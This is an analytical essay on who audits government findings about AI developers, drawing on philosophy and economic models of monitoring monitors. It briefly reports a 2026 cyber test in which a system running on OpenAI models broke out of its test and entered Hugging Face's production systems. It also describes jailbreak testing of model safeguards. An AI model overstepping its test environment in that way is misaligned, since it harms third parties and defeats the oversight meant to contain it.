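# Who checks the AI regulator? Auditing and contesting official technical judgements about AI developers

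## What is being checked, and by whom

Governments have begun to make technical judgements about AI developers and their models. These are official findings based on specialist evidence, such as a capability test or a risk estimate. Officials might conclude that a model can break into computer networks unaided, or that a company's safeguards against misuse are too weak. Some findings appear only in reports that few people read. Others lead to warnings, conditions on a release or orders, such as the one the US government issued in June 2026 against models made by the developer Anthropic.

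Such a finding involves two separate checks. In a first-order check, the regulator checks what a developer says or has built. In a second-order check, the regulator's judgement is checked by someone else, such as a court, a parliamentary committee, another country's testing institute, a group of university researchers or the developer itself. Failures of the two checks need different remedies, although they are easy to confuse because either one leaves the public relying on a statement that nobody independent has tested. Better access to models helps a regulator that cannot see what it is judging, but it doesn't help a developer or citizen who thinks the regulator misread the evidence.

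### The judgements and the bodies that make them

Official findings about AI fall into four kinds. The most familiar kind is about what a model can do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Evaluators test this kind of ability by giving the model tasks, such as attacking a practice network, and recording how far it gets. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, so a success proves the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up early.

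Other findings concern how strong a model's safeguards are. Testers try to get the model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse, such as helping to make a nerve agent. A technique that works is called a jailbreak, and the finding might be that a skilled tester needed two days to find one.

Estimating the size of a risk requires more than tests. To judge whether releasing a model would make a biological attack more likely, officials need to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They also need to know how many people would attempt such an attack, what those people could manage without the model, and what else would stop them. The methods are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without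 it.

Finally, officials may have to judge whether a developer followed a rule. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an official could find that a company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised in its framework. Most of the evidence in such a case is paperwork, and the dispute may be over what the rule means.

Some of the bodies that make these judgements are not regulators in the strict sense. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The unit's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and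 Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its published work carries the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It cannot grant or withdraw licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it", in a 2025 speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

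A different American agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), makes one of the more consequential capability judgements. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of this signals-intelligence service decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models".

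Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release. It dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the reorganisation described in that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The EU AI Office and California's authorities are closer to ordinary regulators because both work under statutes. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious safety incidents, and the Attorney General can sue developers that break the state's law.

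### Two weak links

An agency can buy a car to crash-test it, but it has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased AI model, and where access depends on consent, the developer can refuse. The developer holds the model, the training data, the records of how people use it and most of the computing power, and it employs most of the people who understand it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, and that the report reached the prime minister in Parliament. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British oversight.

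Jake Taylor, who set up the federal testing effort at NIST in 2023, wrote in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the team needed to work alongside the developers' engineers but had neither the money nor the access to do so. Taylor also describes a test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, in which a system running on OpenAI's models found a loophole and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, but OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. An official without OpenAI's logs would have had little hope of tracing it faster.

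Resources differ widely between governments. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned. The institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It built this expertise partly by hiring from the industry it tests, and its chief technology officer used to lead a governance team at OpenAI.

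First-order checks are still useful. The US government is better able to audit AI in 2026 than it was in 2023, when *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, found no US agency well placed or funded to do so. In May, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and ExecutiveGov reported that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Government testers see things that no other outsider sees, but only with the developer's permission.

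Anyone who wants to check the regulator needs most of what the regulator needed, as well as the regulator's own record. That record is often closed, meaning that the affected party or the public may not see the evidence behind a decision. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

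Legislators have also had trouble getting a meeting with the AI Security Institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, asked for one in July 2026 and complained to the institute's director in September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A slow reply is not the same as secrecy, but the committee cannot question the institute until they meet.

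Commercial confidentiality also keeps evidence from outsiders. A developer will not hand over an unreleased model without promises of nondisclosure, which are reasonable, but they also stop officials from showing a third party what they saw. This is one reason the openness of official findings varies so much from model to model. NIST's list of CAISI's recent output includes items on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. An outside laboratory can run those models itself, which it cannot do with a model still inside an American company.

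Time is also short. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology relative to the governments that have to respond kept her up at night. A court that takes a year over a case will often be ruling on a model that its developer has already replaced. There are also few independent experts, because most people able to redo a frontier evaluation work for a developer or a government institute, or take money from one. The best-informed critic of a regulator's finding is usually the developer, which has a stake in the answer.

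Officials have a serious argument for secrecy, because publishing what they test for shows an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this long ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and NIST worked in the open on its standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which Taylor thinks is why people trust them. This is a good reply for test methods but a weaker one for the test questions, because a strong cipher stays strong after publication, while a developer can train a model on published questions until the score is meaningless. Taylor wants a public tier of evaluations beside the classified one, which would leave room for withholding some questions.

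### Ways to check a judgement, and ways for it to go wrong

The British finding about Mythos could be checked in three ways. A process review would examine whether the testers followed their protocol, recorded failures as well as successes and heard the developer's objections. A lawyer or a public auditor could do this from documents alone. A substantive review would examine whether the finding is correct on the evidence. The reviewer would need the expertise to read the logs of the model's attempts and decide whether they support "substantially more capable". Replication would repeat the test independently to see whether the result recurs, which requires the model, the computing power and a description of the test detailed enough to follow.

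Replication is the strictest of these checks for many purposes, but a second team that repeats a badly designed test will get the same misleading answer, and only somebody who questions the design will notice. A second check can also take less work than the first. Taylor points to mathematics, where an OpenAI model produced proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. Similarly, a jailbreak may take days to find but only moments to rerun, if the checker has access to the same version of the model. There is no similarly quick way to check a finding that no jailbreak exists.

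The most useful check depends on what has gone wrong. A regulator can miss a danger, for instance because its testers had two weeks and users later had six months. It can also raise a false alarm. Guha and colleagues recall the panic over synthetic biology in 2010, when the announcement of a laboratory-made life form led to a congressional hearing and fears of home-made plagues that did not come. They compare it to a 2023 exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and came away with the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Neither scare was an official finding, and a comparison made with the chatbots of 2023 can't be applied to the models of 2026. But the exercise left out a step that a check of any risk estimate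 should still look for, which is finding out what the same people could have done without the model.

A regulator's false alarms get more scrutiny than the dangers it misses. A company harmed by a false alarm knows at once and has lawyers to contest it. When a regulator wrongly clears a model, the company has no reason to object, and the people at risk do not know there is anything to contest. A system that relies on developers' appeals to check the regulator will therefore catch mostly false alarms.

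The other two failures have to do with motive. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. CAISI's remit gives some reason to watch for this, since CAISI tests American models but is also the industry's main point of contact in government and is charged with resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Pretext occurs when officials give a technical reason for a decision they made on other grounds, as when an agency calls a company a security risk because of a political quarrel. The technical finding may be accurate, but the agency may have ignored the same fault in a friendlier company. Replicating the finding would not reveal this, so a reviewer also needs the agency's internal correspondence and evidence of how it treated comparable companies.

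Both worries came up in autumn 2026, when the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the unit might gain prominence and money. The short line of command could also help an official who wanted a damaging finding about a company out of favour. So far there is evidence of an opportunity to influence results, but no evidence that anyone has altered one.

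### Five questions

A reader can take apart any dispute over a technical judgement with five questions:

1. What exactly was claimed, and by what standard?
2. What record was kept?
3. Who else could see it?
4. Who was competent to redo the work or rule on it?
5. Could their finding change the outcome in time?

To label a model a "covered frontier model", for example, is to claim that its cyber abilities pass a threshold. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell where that threshold is. The record behind the label consists of agencies' assessments under Executive Order 14409, which they share with developers only "as appropriate". A company may therefore never learn how its model scored, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. The NSA's director must consult several other agencies before deciding whether the label applies.

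Competence is harder to check. The same director sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside has the job of catching errors. It suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. But they do take money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the NSA.

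The order has no procedure for appealing the outcome, and like most executive orders it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that wanted to sue would need grounds in some other law. This matters less than it may seem, because the order also rules out mandatory licensing and the label alone cannot block a release. A developer in the voluntary scheme gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. But those 30 days are also about all the time anyone would have to show that the label was wrong before it had its effect.

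## Philosophical answers to who guards the guardians

The difficulty of checking a checker has a Latin tag, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" It stands for an argument that no system of oversight can be complete. If officials need watching because they might be wrong or corrupt, then the people who watch them need watching too, and so on without end. Philosophers call this kind of argument a regress. In steps, it runs as follows:

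1. Anyone who holds authority over others may make mistakes with it or abuse it.
2. An authority that may do either needs a checker.
3. Whoever checks an authority also holds authority.
4. A checker must be someone new, who is not already lower down the chain.
5. No chain of checkers can go on for ever.
6. Therefore some authority lacks the checker it needs.

Steps 1 to 4 together imply an endless chain of guardians, which step 5 rules out. Nobody disputes step 5, because the number of people is finite, so each classic answer rejects one of the first four. Plato, in the *Republic*, denied step 1 for a few people of exceptional character. James Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the new US Constitution, denied step 4 by having officials check one another in a circle. The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *Panopticon*, denied step 3, because members of the public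 who look in on an official have no office to abuse. Many democrats give a fourth answer, denying step 2 for people who would bear the harm of their own mistakes.

### Virtue, rivalry, publicity and the people at risk

Plato describes an ideal city that picks its rulers, the guardians, for their character. The city tests candidates from childhood with hardship, fear and pleasure, and rejects anyone who loses sight of what is best for the city. One speaker finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guardian, but he is discussing drunkenness at that point.

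Plato relies on rules as well as the guardians' character. He compares guardians who turn on the citizens to sheepdogs that attack the flock like wolves. When Glaucon says that the guardians' education will surely prevent this, Socrates declines to vouch for it and adds some rules. Guardians may own nothing beyond necessities and may not handle gold or silver. They live on a fixed allowance, in houses that anyone may enter at will. Today we would call this a conflict-of-interest policy with a right of inspection. An AI regulator that vets its staff and forbids them to hold shares in developers takes a similar approach, and it too needs trustworthy people to do the vetting. Good character also does not prevent honest mistakes.

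The question of who guards the guardians comes from a joke about marriage. In Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, from the early second century, friends advise locking up a wife. The poet asks who will guard the guards, adding that "the wife plans ahead and begins with them", as translated in *Beyond Juvenal* (2018) in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. Wikipedia's *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* gives a longer version of the passage, which scholars are not sure Juvenal wrote, in which the guards keep quiet about the woman's affairs in return for her favours.

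The joke gives a cause for the guards' failure that the numbered argument leaves out. The person they are guarding has every reason to try to corrupt them first. A second guard hired on the same terms could be corrupted by the same offer. An AI regulator that needs a developer's consent to test a model is in a similar position, because the developer can give or withhold that consent.

Madison assumed that officials would not be angels. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) The Constitution would give each branch the legal means to resist the others, and its members a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This works only if the branches are independent, so the members of one should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another or setting their pay. By that standard, CAISI and the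 NSA are poor checks on each other, because both answer to the same president. Congress and the courts are better placed, and so is California, since Madison also expected the states and the federal government to control each other.

Madison made an exception for judges. Because they need unusual qualifications, he would select them by whatever method best finds those qualifications, even if another branch made the choice. Permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. A panel of technical reviewers could be selected and given tenure in the same way. He was warier of an absolute veto, because an official might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

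Rivals can also collude at the public's expense, though game theorists have worked out some conditions under which they won't. A more basic problem is that rivalry gives officials a motive to attack a finding whether or not it is wrong. A congressional committee that wants to embarrass an agency will search hard for errors but may not be able to recognise them.

In letters written in 1787, Bentham described the Panopticon, a design for a round prison. The cells would run around the edge, and an inspector would sit in the middle behind blinds so that prisoners could never tell whether he was watching. He would also be able to see how the junior keepers treated each prisoner. Bentham presented this as a satisfactory answer to the question of who guards the guardians, but it doesn't settle who guards the inspector.

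Bentham's better answer comes later in the same letter, where he opens the Panopticon to "the body of the curious at large". Visitors would help a faithful keeper and act as "witnesses and judges" of an unfaithful one, whether they came out of concern or idle curiosity. Marchesin (2025), in *Il Demopticon di Jeremy Bentham*, argues that scholars who treat the Panopticon purely as a model of harmful surveillance overlook Bentham's support for representative democracy.

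Bentham also noticed that staff in an ordinary prison have time to prepare for an inspector, who can see only one cell at a time. In the Panopticon, the inspector would see the whole prison at once. An agency that shows outsiders only the test logs it has picked can likewise prepare for inspection.

Publicity works best when observers can see a problem for themselves. A prison visitor can recognise a beaten prisoner, but a visitor to a testing laboratory cannot tell by looking whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. Bentham also allowed for closing the doors where there were "very special reasons", and an agency has such a reason if it holds a working method for getting nerve-agent instructions out of a model.

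Finally, the chain of checkers can end with the people who would suffer from a wrong judgement. Officials need checkers largely because their errors harm other people. People who decide for themselves suffer from their own mistakes, so nobody above them has to protect others from them. Madison called dependence on the people "the primary controul on the government" and treated rivalry between branches as a backup. John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that these people also have some expertise, because the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

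This answer is weaker than it sounds when applied to AI. People do not feel a higher risk of a biological attack until an attack happens. Many of the people at risk from an American model live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. A majority can also accept a risk that falls mostly on a minority. Madison worried about such majorities, and his remedy was a country with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form.

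### How a layperson can judge an expert

None of these answers explains how a voter, a visitor or a rival official could tell a sound technical finding from an unsound one. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that laypeople usually can't, and that it is rational for them to defer to experts. They have not done the research behind an expert's claim and may be unable to. They often cannot weigh the evidence, and sometimes cannot understand it, but they can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim.

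Experts are in the same position with each other. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment of the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

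Hardwig allows laypeople to raise objections, even devastating ones, but holds that only someone with the expert's training can say whether an objection succeeds. Consulting a second expert about the first extends and refines the layperson's reliance on experts but does not end it. He makes an exception when there is evidence that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, which can justify refusing to defer. On this view, a parliamentary committee is better placed to ask who paid for an evaluation than to ask whether its statistics were right.

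Deference also has conditions, and a closed record can break them. According to Hardwig, a layperson needs good reason to believe that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, and the chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. Suppose that Parliament relies on a minister, the minister relies on a testing institute, and the institute has relied on the developer's own report because it never got the model. Then nobody in government has checked the developer's claims. A process review would at least reveal this.

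Hardwig also says that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. Ben Almassi disputes this in a 2007 reply, *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Both sides can accept that a layperson needs some grounds for thinking the expert reliable, and that matters more here than their dispute.

### Five kinds of evidence, with the record closed

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks what grounds a novice could have for trusting one supposed expert over another when they disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A dispute between an AI regulator and a developer over a finding fits his case well. If the regulator's record is closed, the public loses some, but not all, of this evidence.

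When a regulator keeps its record closed, outsiders first lose the chance to compare the arguments. Goldman thinks novices who cannot fully follow a technical argument can still notice when one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back, which is some sign of greater expertise. But they must hear the exchange. A regulator with a closed record cannot reply to a developer's public criticism without revealing what it is keeping secret, so it may appear to lose the argument even when it is right. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, distrusts this kind of evidence even in open debate, because well-prepared speakers can outperform real experts who debate poorly.

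Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent, which Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let H be the claim that a model is dangerous, and let X and Y stand for two agencies each concluding that it is. The strength of their joint evidence is a ratio: how probable it is that both would reach this conclusion if H were true, divided by how probable it is if H were false. That ratio splits into two factors:

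P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second factor is what Y's agreement adds. Suppose X labels 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones as dangerous. Its finding of danger then has a ratio of 4, meaning that it multiplies the odds of danger by four. If Y runs its own tests, with the same accuracy and with errors unrelated to X's, and also finds danger, the two findings together have a ratio of 16. If Y instead endorses 90% of X's findings whether they are true or false, the second factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 4. Adding more agencies that endorse findings in this way also leaves the ratio at 4.

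Goldman describes two ways for a second assessor to be independent enough of the first for its agreement to count. It can gather its own evidence, or it can examine the first assessor's reasons for flaws the first missed. Both require access to the model or to the file. Agreement among government bodies is therefore still useful when the record is closed, provided that the public can find out which bodies ran tests or examined the evidence and which simply concurred. The agencies that the NSA's director must consult before labelling a model a "covered frontier model" could be checking the evidence or simply concurring.

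Credentials are easier to use when findings are secret, because an agency can publish its staff's qualifications without publishing their findings. But general qualifications provide little evidence that a particular test was done well. Levy adds that in long-running disputes there are people with excellent credentials on both sides, and that asking experts to rate other experts leaves the novice to decide which raters to trust. A stronger check would let an outside expert with a security clearance read the file and report whether the evidence supports the finding. The public would still have to trust that expert, but the expert would have seen the evidence and would not work for the agency.

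Goldman calls information about interests one of the more accessible clues for a novice, and most of it is available outside the closed file. Outsiders can often find out who funds an agency, who can dismiss its head and where its officials go to work next. Goldman shows how much such facts can matter by citing a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

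A figure like that shows which way a body of findings may lean, but it cannot show that any one finding is wrong. It also helps little when both sides have something at stake, as a regulator and a developer normally do. Public facts about interests do not settle an accusation of pretext either.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Only an expert can say in advance whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. A novice who has watched a forecaster get many such predictions right has good reason to believe the next one. Some official findings about AI can also be checked later. If an agency says that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and the developer later publishes the weights, outside laboratories can test the claim.

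This evidence is unreliable if the agency can disclose its successes and withhold its failures from a closed record. The agency could avoid suspicion of selective disclosure by depositing a dated, sealed copy of every finding with a court or an auditor, who would publish all of them after a fixed period.

Some findings would remain hard to score even then. Levy points out that when new brake pads work well, we learn that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the car needed them. Similarly, if a regulator makes a developer strengthen a model's safeguards and no attack follows, the regulator may have prevented one, or there might not have been one anyway. Risk estimates are also hard to score. If an official puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, we would expect ten years without one whether the estimate was right or far too high.

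Levy's conclusion is more pessimistic than Goldman's. He argues that applying any of the five kinds of evidence in a serious dispute takes expertise, so novices can only extend the trust they already have in some institutions to new people and claims. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will check credentials just as carefully and become more mistaken. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones.

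Levy is persuasive about citizens who face an existing dispute, especially when someone is spending money to confuse them. A regulator's designer has more options, because they can decide what evidence will exist. Levy ends with a similar recommendation, to build institutions that make the outward signs of reliability match actual reliability, as trade associations once did for buyers who no longer knew their sellers.

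### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) implies that a panel of reviewers would not be entitled to overrule the regulator just because they knew better. He answers anyone who claims power on the basis of expertise with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian, for example, may know exactly what her neighbour should eat and still have no right to decide his meals.

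Estlund holds that a justification for power over people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so someone's claim to rule because they know best fails that test even if they do know best. He defends democratic procedures partly for their competence, since they tend to do better than chance at finding good answers. He compares them to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken.

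Hardwig defends deference about what to believe, so his argument is compatible with Estlund's objection. The NSA director's skill at measuring cyber abilities is a reason to believe the measurement, but any power to act on it against a developer has to come from law. For the same reason, a review panel of professors needs a legal mandate, and a developer cannot claim final authority because it understands its model best. The objection applies less to advisory findings because nobody has to obey them, although a government's public warning can drive away a company's customers without any order.

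### When checking does harm

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that adding checks can leave the public worse off. Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Auditors could not examine all that work directly, so they increasingly examined the organisations' own systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. This could produce a lot of reassurance and paperwork with little evidence that the underlying work had improved. An AI regulator could likewise keep thorough records of tests that were too easy.

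In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that targets and constant reporting were distracting doctors, teachers and police officers from their work. She said the new controls had not made the public more trusting and could even feed suspicion. Her own answer to the regress was that every guarantee is incomplete, so a long series of guarantees is no better than a short one unless it ends in somebody people have reason to trust.

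The best reply is that Power and O'Neill mainly criticise one way of checking, in which a distant auditor reviews procedures and counts what is easy to count. O'Neill asked for "intelligent accountability", meaning independent judgement by people with the time and knowledge to assess the work, which is close to substantive review. Each year, a reviewer could choose a few of a regulator's findings at random and thoroughly redo the tests behind them, creating little paperwork for the other findings. Her point about trust also counts against closed records, because she wanted people to trust those who deserve it, and they need some evidence to tell who does.

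Part of the objection still stands, because reviews take time from the people under review. At an agency as small as CAISI, an evaluator who spends a week preparing files for an auditor has one less week to test a model that may be about to be released.

### What argument alone can settle

The regress argument is valid, and its conclusion is true of every real government if an authority "needs" a checker for each error it could possibly make, which is a very high standard. Suppose that a regulator gets one in ten yes-or-no findings wrong, and that a reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors. One finding in a hundred then stays wrong. Adding a second reviewer of the same quality would cut that to one in a thousand without an endless chain of reviewers, as long as the second did not tend to miss the same errors as the first.

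But reviewers also overturn correct findings. If the first reviewer wrongly reverses one correct finding in twenty, that adds 4.5 errors per hundred findings, and the overall error rate falls only from 10% to 5.5%. If the same reviewer checks a better regulator, one that is wrong only 2% of the time, the error rate rises to 5.1%.

Whether a second-order check helps depends on how often the regulator is wrong, how often the reviewer is wrong, and how far they share blind spots. Philosophers can identify these quantities, but someone has to measure them, for instance by giving inspectors cases with known answers or testing how well lay judges pick the right expert. The type of error matters too, because clearing a dangerous model may do far more damage than delaying a safe one. A reviewer who adds errors overall could still be worth having if most of the added errors are delays to safe models.

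## Formal models of monitoring the monitor

A regulator's error rate depends partly on how hard its staff look and whether they report what they find. Economists have modelled both by assuming a monitor who does whatever brings the greatest reward, then looking for rewards that would make such a person check carefully and tell the truth. These rewards can be anything the monitor values, including money, promotion, reputation or a future job.

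### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, journal version 1986) studies an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor reports on the agent, and a principal pays them both. In Tirole's running example, the agent is a factory worker and the supervisor is an engineer who samples the worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones, while the principal sees only that the pieces arrived.

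If the principal can observe every payment, a fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay when the report is bad. This fails if the worker can pay the engineer in secret. A bad report costs the worker money and gains the engineer nothing, so the worker can offer a bribe that leaves both better off if the engineer undercounts the faults. Tying the engineer's pay to the report doesn't help, because the two will choose whichever report earns them the most in total and split the money. The report then carries no information about the faults, so the principal gains nothing by hiring an engineer.

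This result assumes that the two can keep to a secret deal and that the principal has no other evidence of quality. If she later sees evidence of the true quality, such as customers' complaints, she can tie the engineer's pay to it, and the engineer becomes useful again.

When a government agency tests a developer's model, the public is in the principal's position. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take some form other than money. A developer could, for example, offer the agency continued access to its models. Later incidents could serve as the outside evidence of quality, but they may come years after the agency's finding.

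Tirole also thought that long relationships make secret deals easier to sustain, which would explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. As evidence that supervisors cover for their subordinates, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Foremen there usually sided with the employees, and managers found it very hard to learn from them what was happening in the workshops. Government testers may be less inclined to cover for AI developers, because they don't work beside them every day as the foremen did with their employees.

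### Guards in a circle and guards in a chain

The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize for work on designing rules for self-interested people. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), argues that rules can fail even at a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Some economists had called such situations self-enforcing. Hurwicz objected that they were counting only the moves that the rules allow, when a player might still gain by lying or taking a bribe. To find out whether a set of rules will hold, one has to include the illegal moves and check that players gain less from them than from the legal ones.

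Hurwicz then describes three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The first guard also watches the third, so three guards are enough where an infinite number seemed necessary. Hurwicz doesn't specify what the guards can see of each other or what they earn. He says only that the arrangement works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful, which assumes most of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

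Hurwicz suggests that this success could come from "intervenors", people who are honest themselves and have the power to discourage dishonesty in others. Voters can act as the top guardians if they can throw out officials who tolerate corruption. He also gives a case in which self-interest was enough, without intervenors or voters. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced those officials' careers, and it worked because they had more to gain from exposing the bribes than from sharing them.

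Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, thinks the circle is vulnerable to collusion, since each guard has some indirect control over the guard watching him. His own model is a chain in which every guard is a new person. The first guard investigates a possible criminal, the second investigates whether the first accused honestly, and so on. Investigating takes effort and sometimes fails. A guard who exposes the previous one earns a reward, and the exposed guard pays a fine. Neighbouring guards can also settle privately.

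Under these conditions the rewards have to keep growing:

1. Exposing a guard must pay at least as much as that guard would lose, or the two will agree to hide the discovery.
2. A guard can also collect the reward by inventing an accusation. To deter this, the fine for inventing one must be larger than the reward, because the inventor will sometimes get away with it.
3. Each guard's reward must therefore be larger than the reward of the guard before.

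If 80% of invented accusations end in a fine, the fine must be at least 1.25 times the reward. A £10,000 reward for the first guard then requires a reward of at least £93,000 for the eleventh and £867,000 for the twenty-first. Ending the chain early doesn't help, because nobody checks the last guard and he therefore has no reason to investigate. The guard before him has nothing to fear from him, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier guard. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians if there is any limit on rewards and fines.

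The proof assumes guards with no ethical motives, and Strulovici takes it as a sign of how much real institutions depend on people who have some. A reviewer at the end of the chain who would investigate honestly for a fixed salary could stop the unravelling. A body that hears appeals against an AI regulator therefore needs members whom neither side can buy, but it doesn't need to pay them more than the regulator's staff earn.

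### Testing the monitor with arranged violations

Rahman (2012), *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows how to motivate a monitor who cares only about money. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, because she is too busy to check them herself. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. The fixed salary that kept Tirole's engineer honest therefore fails when checking takes effort.

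In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot tell which kind of night it is without counting.

Rahman gives the arithmetic in a second example, in which an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner privately tells Friday to work with probability μ and to idle the rest of the time. Robinson doesn't hear the instruction. He earns 1/μ for correctly reporting work, 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting idleness, and nothing for a wrong report. Checking on Friday costs him effort worth 1. If μ is 0.9, the two payments are about 1.11 and 10, and Robinson has three main options:

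- If he checks and tells the truth, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, less 1 for the effort, which leaves 1.
- If he always reports work without looking, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.
- If he always reports idleness without looking, he expects 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Robinson is indifferent, so raising both payments slightly makes honest checking his best choice. But if the owner arranges for the worker to be idle only one time in a hundred, the payment for spotting it rises to 100. Rahman accepts that real employers cannot make unlimited payments.

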